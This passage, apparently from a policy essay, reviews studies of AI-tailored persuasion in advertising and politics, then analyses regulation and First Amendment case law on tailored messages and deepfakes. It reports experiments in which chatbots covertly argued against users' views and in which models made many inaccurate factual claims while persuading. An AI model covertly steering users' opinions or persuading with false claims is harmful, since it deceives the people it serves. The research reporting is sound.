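The evidence from advertising is weaker. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write a one-line phone advertisement for people high in openness, and asked 100 of their 400 participants to rate it. Within that group, those who scored high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for the rest. The study had no untailored advertisement for comparison, so it can't measure the gain from tailoring.

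In a second study, with 800 participants, Meguellati and colleagues dropped tailoring and compared complete AI-made advertisements with human-made ones. The AI versions relied on broad appeals, such as expert endorsement or popularity, and 59.1% of participants preferred them. Participants judged only one pair of advertisements for each type of appeal, so the figure may not apply to other advertisements. Still, if AI can improve the message that everybody gets, a tailored message must be more persuasive to outperform it.

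### When tailoring backfires

Tailoring a message to the wrong facts can work worse than not tailoring it at all. In Caffier and colleagues' first experiment, mismatched posts reduced donations. In their second, mismatched posts each raised 11.0% of the bonus, almost exactly as much as general posts. In both experiments, participants found mismatched AI posts less persuasive than general AI posts but rated mismatched and general human posts about equally. Perhaps GPT-4.5 followed the tailoring instruction more closely than the human writers did, so its posts stood out more when they reached the wrong reader.

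Even accurate information about a person can be a poor guide to what will persuade them. Meguellati and colleagues also tested advertisements written for people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. Those people were less inclined to buy than other participants, though the difference could have been due to chance.

LSE Impact of Social Sciences (2025) describes a study of climate messages tailored to individuals. Support for climate protection fell more among people sent a message the researchers expected them to dislike than it rose among people sent one they were expected to like. The tailored messages worked better than a broad appeal only among people who already favoured climate action. An opponent of climate policy could therefore reduce support for it by sending people the arguments most likely to put them off.

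Whether tailoring helps also depends on how the sender builds its system. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) studied replies that urge people who post abuse online to be more civil. Nearly 4,800 participants compared general AI replies with six kinds that drew on the online community, the conversation or the abusive person's earlier comments. Two kinds did as well as the general replies or slightly better, and four did worse.

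One of the best versions and one of the worst used the same conversation and the same ten earlier comments, so personal information did not cause the failures. The worse version used a model that the researchers had trained further on online arguments, and about 91% of its replies never asked the person to behave better. Participants judged whether the replies would persuade someone else. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment in which replies tailored to the original post made people more abusive, while general warnings reduced hateful posts.

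### Ratings, attitudes and behaviour

These studies measured different outcomes. Simchon and Cima asked how persuasive a message seemed, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for a policy. Meguellati asked about intentions to buy, and Matz asked what people would pay, but neither study involved actual sales. Only Caffier and colleagues measured what people did with real money, and no participant had more than 10 cents to give.

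Ratings are a rough guide to behaviour. In Caffier and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between a post's rating and the donation it received was between 0.34 and 0.38, so many people praised a post but donated little to it. In the second experiment, participants rated tailored and general AI posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, although tailored posts as a whole raised more money. Matz and colleagues found the opposite in a study where each person saw only one version of an advertisement. People rated the versions that suited them higher but did not offer to pay reliably more.

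Matz and colleagues told some participants that AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities, and they still preferred the ones that matched their own. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements in three studies and found a similar result. Fung and Lessig's proposed disclaimer would tell voters how a message reached them, which may be worth knowing, but these studies give little reason to expect it to cancel the effect of tailoring.

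### When half a percentage point pays

Suppose a company writes to a million people, and tailoring raises the share who become customers by half a percentage point over the best single message. The company gains 5,000 extra customers, or one for every 200 messages. It would pay for delivery either way, so the only relevant cost is what tailoring adds to each message. Tailoring is worthwhile if the profit from one customer is more than 200 times that added cost.

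Kloiber's energy bill was about 2.5 cents a letter. The table compares this with a cheaper system and with one in which an employee paid $20 an hour spends a minute checking each message. The first and last rows are illustrations.

| Extra cost per message | Cost for a million messages | Cost per extra customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents, with a cheaper model | $1,000 | $0.20 |
| 2.5 cents, as for Kloiber's energy | $25,000 | $5 |
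| About 36 cents, with energy and a human check | About $358,000 | About $72 |

A company that makes $50 on each air purifier would earn an extra $250,000 before these costs. It would profit from tailoring in the first two cases but lose money if it had to check every message. A broker expecting $500 from each new client would profit in all three. A legal duty to read each message would therefore discourage tailoring much more for cheap products than for expensive ones.

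The same calculation is less reliable for elections. Hackenburg and Margetts measured average support on a scale, and a half-point shift could mean that a million voters each moved very slightly and none changed their vote. Changing 5,000 people's votes could decide a close race, but none of these experiments measured votes.

A gain this small is also very hard to detect. A researcher would ordinarily need about 157,000 people in each group to distinguish a message that persuades 50.5% of people from one that persuades 50%. Hackenburg and Margetts had 8,587 people in total. Calculated from their published figures, the effect of tailoring plausibly lies between a loss of about 3.6 points and a gain of about 0.8, so their result is consistent with a half-point gain but also with a much larger loss. A company with a million customers could run a large enough test on them and would not have to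 publish the results.

Mistakes could easily cancel a gain of half a point. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, a mismatched argument did about 3.1 points worse than a general one. If correct tailoring gained half a point and wrong tailoring lost 3.1, a sender with wrong information about more than one recipient in seven would do better to send everyone the same message. That probably overstates the danger, since most real errors concern one detail, and mismatched posts in the second donation experiment cost the charities almost nothing. A sender could reduce errors by having someone check each message, but at $20 an hour this would cost about 13 times as much as Kloiber's energy.

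## Whether AI conversations persuade people outside experiments

In a conversation, people can say what they care about, so the sender doesn't have to guess as the writer of a tailored letter does. A homeowner may ignore a letter about solar panels because it doesn't address her worry about what happens to the panels if she sells the house. If a language model texts her and she raises this, it can answer immediately, then address her next objection. It doesn't need personal data to do this because she supplies the information herself. The sender can also record which answers worked and use them on other people, as Fung and Lessig imagined Clogger doing.

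In experiments, conversations with AI usually change people's opinions, and in the largest study they did so more than written messages did. But the researchers recruited people to have these conversations, and someone who gets an unexpected text from a campaign has much less reason to reply.

### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers gave each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

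GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had personal data about the participant. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were then 81.2% higher than in debates between two people who had no personal data about each other.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81.2% increase in the odds doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81.2% more people. Suppose 30% of those who debate another person end up on the opponent's side. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives about 0.78, which means GPT-4 would win over 44%. If human opponents won over 50%, GPT-4 would win over 64%. The experiment was fairly small, and the true increase in odds could plausibly be from 26% to 161%. In the first example, GPT-4 might therefore win over between 35% and 53% of people.

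The comparison also combines the effect of debating a machine with the effect of personal data, which the human opponents didn't have. Without the six facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original article reported that the facts gave GPT-4 a statistically significant advantage over GPT-4 without them, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced this result to a calculation error. After correction, the facts raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a plausible range from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The study therefore doesn't establish that tailoring helped.

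Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, convert the 81.2% to an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, which helps in comparing studies that use different scales. They also once describe the 81.2% as an increase in the probability of persuasion from personalization, but it is an increase in odds and compares GPT-4 with humans.

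The debate format may have helped GPT-4 too. Participants spent four minutes writing arguments for their assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to become more attached to that side. Some of GPT-4's advantage may come from avoiding that reaction, but a voter who receives a text hasn't just written arguments against its position.

### Facts, tailoring and accuracy

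Two larger studies appeared in December 2025, one in Science and one in Nature. In the Science study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Participants had to complete only two turns to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

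Some participants instead read a 200-word message from one of the same models. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6. Conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a written message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for interaction, but Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample, so their result is probably more reliable.

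They also tried three methods of tailoring: telling the model what the participant thought and why, training models on conversations that included personal data, and using such data to choose the most persuasive reply. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, or about 5% of the total. The sample was large enough to place the gain between 0.22 and 0.64 points, which the smaller experiments on written messages could not do. But the model responded to what people wrote even in the untailored conversations, so the 0.43 points measure the value of knowing about someone beforehand, not of adapting to their replies.

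Factual claims mattered much more. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values did less well. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A model can produce 25 relevant claims in a few minutes without looking anything up, which a person would struggle to match.

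Many of those claims were wrong. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to emphasise facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. Those conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, so a participant would read almost seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

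The model probably made false claims because it made so many claims, and those falsehoods probably weren't what changed people's minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A sender that checked its system and removed the falsehoods might lose little persuasiveness.

The study also tested something like Clogger's ability to learn. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and had it choose from at least 12 drafts at each turn. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two openly available models, but only about 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of leading commercial ones. With replies chosen this way, a model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a small campaign could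 have a persuasive chatbot without paying for the best model, but it would first need thousands of conversations to train on.

### Conversations about real candidates

People have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about most policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI conversations during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature, 2025). In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

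Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) reports that these conversations raised support for the model's candidate by two or three points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the candidate and when the model discussed policies instead of personality. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* reports shifts of around ten points among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. It also reports that personalization had little benefit in either the Nature or the Science study.

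Lin and colleagues also tested chatbot conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and found double-digit effects. The test had only 500 participants, according to e-mc2.gr's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, but the result fits the general pattern. Voters who have heard about Trump for ten years have less to learn about him from a chatbot than about an issue they have never considered, such as psychedelics.

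As in the Science study, the models' factual claims were persuasive, but some were false. Models supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had instructed all of them to stay factual.

Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to real political settings. But the participants changed their views anyway, so telling people about the AI's aim would probably not cancel its effect, just as warnings did not cancel the effect of tailored advertisements.

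None of this measures behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) comes closer. In its experiments, AI models tried to get participants to sign real British petitions without revealing that aim, and the researchers also measured donations. But the researchers arranged each conversation, so the experiments can't show how many people would have had one otherwise.

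### An eight-week field experiment

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants got used to a chatbot that the researchers had built on two commercial models, doing tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks:

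- 1,422 used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- 1,106 used an ordinary chatbot.
- 632 used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a bot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to raise basic income at most once in a conversation, briefly, and only if it fitted. A supporter of basic income who asked about taxes might read a sentence or two about the policy's drawbacks. The researchers chose this topic because few people have fixed opinions about it and it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. They paid users $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

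Even so, after five weeks only a third of the first group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then gave users in all three groups an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, which increased the first group's share to 60% by the end.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
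| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the text on basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.069, compared with 0.305 to 0.412 for the open conversation.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. With the secret instruction, the share of people who saw the chatbot argue its assigned side rose by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was 0.068 standard deviations, about twice the average across all participants but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded.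 Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained conversation.

The timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. They had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so they don't know how long either effect lasted. An earlier test on the same platform suggests the larger effect would have faded. In that test, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly defended social media's effects on mental health. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 by the final survey.

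Users noticed the covert persuasion a little. They rated the persuading chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could seek more influence by having its chatbot argue harder or more often, but it would then be more likely to lose customers or get caught.

### What this says about campaign texts

Velez and colleagues tested whether the owner of a popular chatbot could quietly change its users' politics. A campaign that texts strangers, by contrast, can raise a topic such as taxes in its first message instead of waiting for the other person to mention it. But it has difficulty getting people to answer. By one vendor's figures, 5 to 20 of every 1,000 people texted have a long conversation.

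If each of those conversations worked as well as the open one about basic income, which shifted support by 21 percentage points, the campaign would gain one to four supporters for every 1,000 people it texted, or 1,000 to 4,000 from a million texts. That could decide a close race, but the estimate is generous. It assumes that unpaid voters are as persuadable as survey participants, that the effect lasts until election day, and that voters change their minds about a candidate as easily as about a policy they have hardly considered. In the American part of the Nature study, the shift was at most three points on a 100-point scale. If 20 people in 1,000 moved that far, average support among everyone texted would rise by 0.06 points.

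Conversations also reach fewer people than written messages, so each one has to persuade more. If a conversation is 1.5 times as persuasive as a written message, 20 conversations have the same total effect as 30 people reading the message. A campaign that sent the same 1,000 voters a good plain text would do better if more than 30 of them read it. A campaign can get the benefits of both by sending a plain text first and letting a model handle the replies, which may be why campaigns already do this.

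The people who reply may be unusual as well. Those who like discussing politics are often strongly committed, and some will reply only to argue. Others will distrust a chatbot working for the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. A warning that it was biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28%, and the people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. Most of the persuasive effect remained, but people may be more willing to change their minds about economic facts than about their choice of candidate.

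Kalla, who co-wrote the basic income study, also wrote the 2018 review with Broockman that found no average effect of campaign contact on votes in general elections. They combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Some of the campaigns used door-to-door canvassers or telephone callers, who can listen to a voter and answer her objections much as a chatbot can, so the ability to converse was not enough to change many votes. Kalla and Broockman did find effects when campaigns contacted voters long before an election and researchers measured the results immediately, but these effects faded. Most AI experiments also measure opinions soon after the conversation, so the effects they report may be just as short-lived.

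The review is limited as evidence about AI because its canvassers could not produce 25 factual claims in a few minutes, and a campaign could never hire enough of them to talk to every voter. It also provides little evidence about contests where voters have no party to guide them. The strongest AI results come from subjects like basic income and the Massachusetts measure, so chatbots may have more influence in referendums and little-known local races than in a presidential race.

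### Whether conversation needs a rule of its own

The Science study gives the best support for regulating AI conversations separately from letters. It found that the conversations were clearly more persuasive than written messages, and that the most persuasive systems were among the least accurate. It gives much less support to a rule that applies only when the sender uses personal data, because on these figures a campaign that gave up all its voter data would lose only about 5% of its chatbot's effect.

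Political consultants could cite Kalla and Broockman to argue that campaign texting changes too few votes to justify new duties. They could also cite the basic income experiment, but only to show that people seldom have political conversations without a reason. The open conversation in that experiment was highly persuasive, so the experiment doesn't show that conversations fail to persuade. Supporters of regulation could cite that result if they admitted that the researchers arranged the conversation and measured its effect immediately.

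The case for a separate rule may be stronger for selling than for elections. A shopper who opens a chat about air purifiers, or an investor who asks a broker's chatbot about a fund, already wants to talk about the product, so the company doesn't have the campaign's problem of getting a reply. These experiments were about politics and can't show how much a sales agent would gain, but many shoppers have weaker opinions about a product than voters have about a candidate.

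For campaign texts, the most informative test would randomly assign voters to receive an AI conversation, a plain text or nothing. After the election, researchers would ask people how they voted and count everyone in each group, including those who never replied to the texts. Counting only the people who replied would mostly repeat what the Science and Nature studies have already shown.

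## Public scrutiny of private messages and the limits of free speech law

Rivals and reporters provide a partial check on public messages, because a candidate who lies in a television advertisement can expect them to respond. A tailored letter may escape that scrutiny. Bassan contrasts newspapers, whose readers all see the same headline, with social media feeds, which in effect give each user a different front page.

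The usual remedies also work only if the injured person knows about the message. The Institute for Free Speech's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) explains that a candidate who objects to a false advertisement normally sends a demand to its sponsor and to the stations carrying it. More determined candidates sue for defamation. A candidate cannot take either step against a letter she does not know about, and a letter has no station to which she could send a demand.

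Mail isn't always private. In 2026 a Montana political committee run by Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, sent voters AI-altered pictures of candidates holding pride flags. The three candidates he targeted found out and complained to the state's commissioner of political practices, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* that the commissioner did not dismiss the complaints until 20 August, after the primary, and treated the pictures as satire.

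### A candidate who makes two promises

Suppose a candidate for mayor has a language model write 100,000 letters. In 30,000 of them, tenants read that she will cap rents, and in 2,000, landlords read that she won't. The other 68,000 don't mention rent. Neither group has any reason to doubt what it reads, and only someone who sees both kinds of letter can notice the contradiction.

With this many recipients, somebody probably will. If 1% of them post their letters online, 300 tenants and 20 landlords will, and her rival's staff can find the letters by searching for her name. A tenants' group might also ask her to repeat the promise at a debate. A promise to a small group is much easier to hide. If she had made the second promise to only 50 large landlords, then at the same rate there would be about a 60% chance that none of them posted it.

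She could reduce the risk by not writing to reporters, her rival's supporters or people who often post about politics. She could also avoid contradicting herself outright. If she promised tenants "fair rents" and landlords "fair returns", someone who compared the letters might find her evasive but couldn't prove she had lied.

### Libraries, records and recipients

Meta and Google publish searchable libraries of political advertisements, showing who paid for each one and roughly how many people saw it. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish the advertisements they carry and the main criteria for targeting them. If the candidate had made her two promises in paid Facebook posts, a reporter could have found both within minutes. These libraries barely reduce recipients' privacy because they describe groups, not individuals. But they leave out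 letters, texts, emails and chatbot conversations, the messages outsiders have the most trouble seeing.

Broadcasting records would be a poor model for filling that gap. According to *Comments to the FCC on Proposed A.I. Rulemaking* (Smith, 2024), federal law requires American stations to record details of political advertisements such as the buyer, the price and the broadcast times, but not the advertisement itself. The omission hardly matters for a broadcast, which anyone can watch, but a similar record of letters wouldn't reveal what the candidate had promised.

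Publishing the letters themselves would reveal a lot about the recipients, and removing names wouldn't always hide who they were, as with Kloiber's letters. Removing every personal detail would protect them better, but it could also remove what an outsider most needed to check.

A law could instead require the sender to keep a copy of every message and produce it when a regulator had grounds to ask. Brokers already have to keep such records. Storage would cost very little, since 100,000 letters of 400 words take up about a quarter of a gigabyte. The records would be useful only once someone had a reason to search them. If one landlord complained, for example, an investigator could search for every letter that mentioned rent and find both promises. But a regulator or a hacker could also learn what the candidate had guessed about each voter. The law could reduce this danger by requiring her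 to store names separately and delete everything after a few years.

Recipients who share their letters mostly give up only their own privacy, and they can spot errors that an official would miss, as Mike McKinley did with Kloiber's letter about his wife. But people tend to share what surprises or annoys them, so a tenant who likes the promised rent cap may say nothing. A news organisation could get a fairer selection by recruiting people in advance to forward every political message they receive. ProPublica tried something similar in 2012, when it asked readers to forward election emails and used software to compare the versions.

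### Reading the instructions given to the AI

The candidate's instructions to the language model might be the best evidence against her. If she told it to promise tenants one thing and landlords another, a single page would prove that she did so deliberately. The page would probably contain few personal details, so disclosing it would do little harm to voters' privacy.

But the instructions might be only "stress whatever this voter cares about". The model could then find both promises among the candidate's past statements, or learn from voters' replies which promise worked on whom. Instructions also don't show what a model will invent. A regulator would need to see the voter data and some finished letters too.

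A chatbot that anyone can use is easier to check than one that texts only selected voters. In January 2024, a group supporting the presidential candidate Dean Phillips released a public chatbot that imitated him and answered questions about his positions. A reporter could question a bot like that first as a tenant and then as a landlord, and compare the answers.

Election campaigns would object to showing rivals their strategy, and they would have some legal support. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protected a California ballot campaign from having to disclose its internal strategy discussions to people suing to overturn the measure. The protection didn't extend to what the campaign had told voters. A campaign's instructions to a language model closely resemble internal strategy, so a state could more easily defend a duty to show them to a regulator in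 confidence than a duty to publish them.

### How many letters a regulator would have to read

A regulator could also read a random sample. Suppose that 1% of the 100,000 letters, or 1,000 of them, contain a false claim. The chance that a randomly chosen letter has no false claim is 0.99. The chance that two letters both have none is 0.99 × 0.99, and for *n* letters it is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, the regulator needs to bring that figure down to 5%:

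0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The regulator must therefore read 299 letters, or 298 if we allow for the fact that nobody would draw the same letter twice. At a minute each, this takes about five hours. The size of the mailing makes almost no difference, and about 300 letters would also be enough for a mailing of a million. The rarity of the false claim matters far more:

| Letters with a false claim, out of 100,000 | Letters to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at a minute each |
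|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 298 | 5 hours |
| 100 | 2,950 | 49 hours |
| 10 | About 25,900 | About 430 hours |
| 1 | 95,000 | About 1,580 hours |

If the official compared the letters, a sample of 300 would almost certainly reveal the candidate's two promises. The sample would contain about 90 letters to tenants and six to landlords, and the chance of drawing no letters to landlords is about 0.2%.

These figures hold only if the official recognises every false claim. If he spots only half of them, he has to read about 600 letters, and he would rarely notice mistakes about recipients' own lives. Finding nothing false in 300 letters would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate was below about 1%, so hundreds of letters could still be false.

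Sampling exposes 0.3% of the letters to an official, which is a much smaller loss of privacy than publishing them all. But voters might reasonably dislike having any official read their political mail, especially one who answers to an elected politician. An independent auditor could read the sample instead, provided the sender didn't choose it.

### What the First Amendment allows

Even if the regulator found both promises, it probably couldn't punish the candidate. In a 2012 case about a man who lied about winning a medal, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment can protect even a deliberate lie. Checks on political messages are therefore mainly useful for informing voters, and their usefulness depends heavily on what the state can make a speaker disclose.

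In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax at a public meeting in Ohio. Some carried no name except "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her own. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled in her favour, holding that Ohio's aims of preventing fraud and informing voters couldn't justify such a broad ban on anonymous leaflets. It left open whether a narrower disclosure requirement could be constitutional.

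In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court let corporations spend freely on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld disclosure rules. A nonprofit had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to advertise it on television without saying who had paid. The Court reasoned that disclosure rules don't stop anyone from speaking, so the government only had to show that the rules were substantially related to a sufficiently important interest. Helping voters know who was speaking about a candidate met that standard.

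The mayoral candidate's 100,000 letters are much more like the television advertisements in *Citizens United* than McIntyre's leaflets. Requiring a disclaimer on each letter would therefore probably be lawful, whether or not the letters were similar to one another. Voters have at least as much need to know who paid for a letter that no reporter will see as who paid for a broadcast, though her lawyer could argue that *Citizens United* was about broadcasts.

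A duty to hand over copies would be harder to defend. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors, partly because the state rarely used the names in its investigations. A rule requiring every election campaign to file every letter, in case the state later needed it, would face the same objection. A state would have a better argument if it asked senders to keep copies and hand them over only after a complaint or as part of a small sample.

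Advertising for goods and services gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by an electricity company, a state may prohibit misleading advertising. It may also restrict truthful advertising if the restriction directly advances a substantial state interest and is no broader than necessary.

Requiring a seller to add information is even easier to justify. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer's newspaper advertisement told clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but not that they might owe court costs. The Court held that the state could make him mention the costs. Such a requirement must be reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A state could probably use this reasoning to make the air purifier company tell shoppers that an AI agent was using what they said to choose its claims, but requiring the same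 notice on the mayoral candidate's letters would face a stricter test.

### Rulings on state AI election laws

State laws on AI in elections mostly cover faked pictures and voices, not tailored text, but the rulings on them show what judges object to. California's AB 2839 restricted realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged it in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, but held the law unconstitutional because California hadn't used the least restrictive means. He also objected that it penalised fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one.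 The order protects only the plaintiffs.

Mendez thought California should have relied on fact-checking and replies from other speakers. He mentioned Community Notes, which lets social media users attach corrections to posts. Outsiders can't attach corrections to a private message, so a state could argue that this alternative doesn't work for private messages. That argument is much stronger for a rule that lets somebody check the messages than for a ban, because checking makes a reply possible.

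He also found the law too vague, partly because the same video might damage a candidate with one viewer and help her with another. This objection may be weaker for tailored messages, because showing the video only to people it is likely to turn against the candidate is some evidence that the sender meant to damage her.

Judge Mendez's approach to labels could cause more trouble for disclosure rules. The state defended its required label on satire by comparing it to campaign finance disclosure, which courts review more leniently. Mendez rejected the comparison and added that even transparency laws get the strictest review if they compel speech. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Citizens United* if it extends to ordinary "paid for by" notices. Other judges may limit it to cases like Kohls's, where the label "would kill the joke," in Mendez's words, and would often have filled the whole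 screen.

The ruling suggests that states could still act against false statements about when, where or how to vote. A regulator sampling letters would face much less legal risk checking for wrong polling dates than judging claims about a rival's record. A separate, narrower law requiring candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements also survived at first. Mendez's earlier order against AB 2839 left it in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

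California also passed AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove or label election fakes. The trial court blocked it under Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. California appealed, and Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) argues that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If Section 230 blocks AB 2655, it might also block a state from making email companies check tailored messages for false claims.

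Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law on deceptive election deepfakes in January 2026, even though it covered only advertisements. The law's definition, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), began with "any information", which might have included text. AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* explains that Park accepted the state's interest in fair elections but found the law too broad, despite its exemption for fakes with a clear disclaimer.

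Montana's law also lost in court in September, when Judge Susan Watters temporarily blocked its enforcement against Bartel and his committee. The law covered only fakes made with intent to injure a candidate's or party's reputation, so it was one-sided in much the same way as California's, although its main sponsor had told KTVQ that it "just requires disclosure". Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports that Watters considered the committee's fear of prosecution legitimate because of the earlier complaints. Although those complaints had failed, they helped Bartel show that the law threatened his speech.

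A federal appeals court refused in February to suspend Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes on the procedural ground that the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

A rule for tailored messages would probably have a better chance of surviving a free speech challenge if it applied to praise and attacks alike and didn't require officials to decide what was deceptive. A requirement to say who paid for a message meets both conditions, but a special label for negative AI-written letters fails the first because it doesn't apply to praise.

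### Letters to neighbours

A rule that covers individual messages could also burden ordinary people. Someone who asks a chatbot to help her write to 30 neighbours about a school tax is doing much the same thing McIntyre did. If she had to keep records of her letters or show an official what she had typed into the chatbot, she might decide not to write. Smith points out that the United States has nearly 520,000 elected officials and that volunteers run many of the campaigns for those offices. He cites a warning from *Citizens United* that the law can't force people to "retain a campaign finance attorney" before they discuss politics.

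Supporters of regulation can reply that a rule need only cover paid or automated sending, but they would have to define both terms carefully. McIntyre paid a professional printer for extra copies of her leaflet, so a rule covering all paid messages would have covered her. The neighbour uses software to write, so a rule covering all automated writing would cover her too. A better rule might apply only when the sender spends a substantial amount, or when software sends many messages that nobody has read beforehand. Either version would exclude the neighbour, and the first would include Kloiber, whose mailing cost nearly $50,000.

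Such limits would answer the objection based on McIntyre, but not a complaint that a law favours some opinions over others. The rule should also exempt recipients who pass a message on. AB 2839 let people sue anyone who republished a prohibited fake. If posting about Kloiber's letter had exposed McKinley to a lawsuit, he might have kept quiet about the mistake.

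## Rules based on targeting, automation or the whole campaign

To cover individually written letters, lawmakers have to count something other than similar copies. A rule might apply when the sender uses personal data, when software does the writing or sending, when a message manipulates its reader, or when the sender's whole campaign reaches enough people. Laws of each kind already exist, and they would treat these three senders quite differently:

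- A candidate has a language model research 40,000 voters online and write each of them a letter, which she prints and posts. Nobody reads most of the letters first.
- An investment adviser has AI draft 30 emails to clients about their own portfolios. He reads and corrects each one before sending it.
- A volunteer texts 600 neighbours from her own phone, asking them to vote for the candidate. She writes the text herself and gets the numbers from a residents' association directory.

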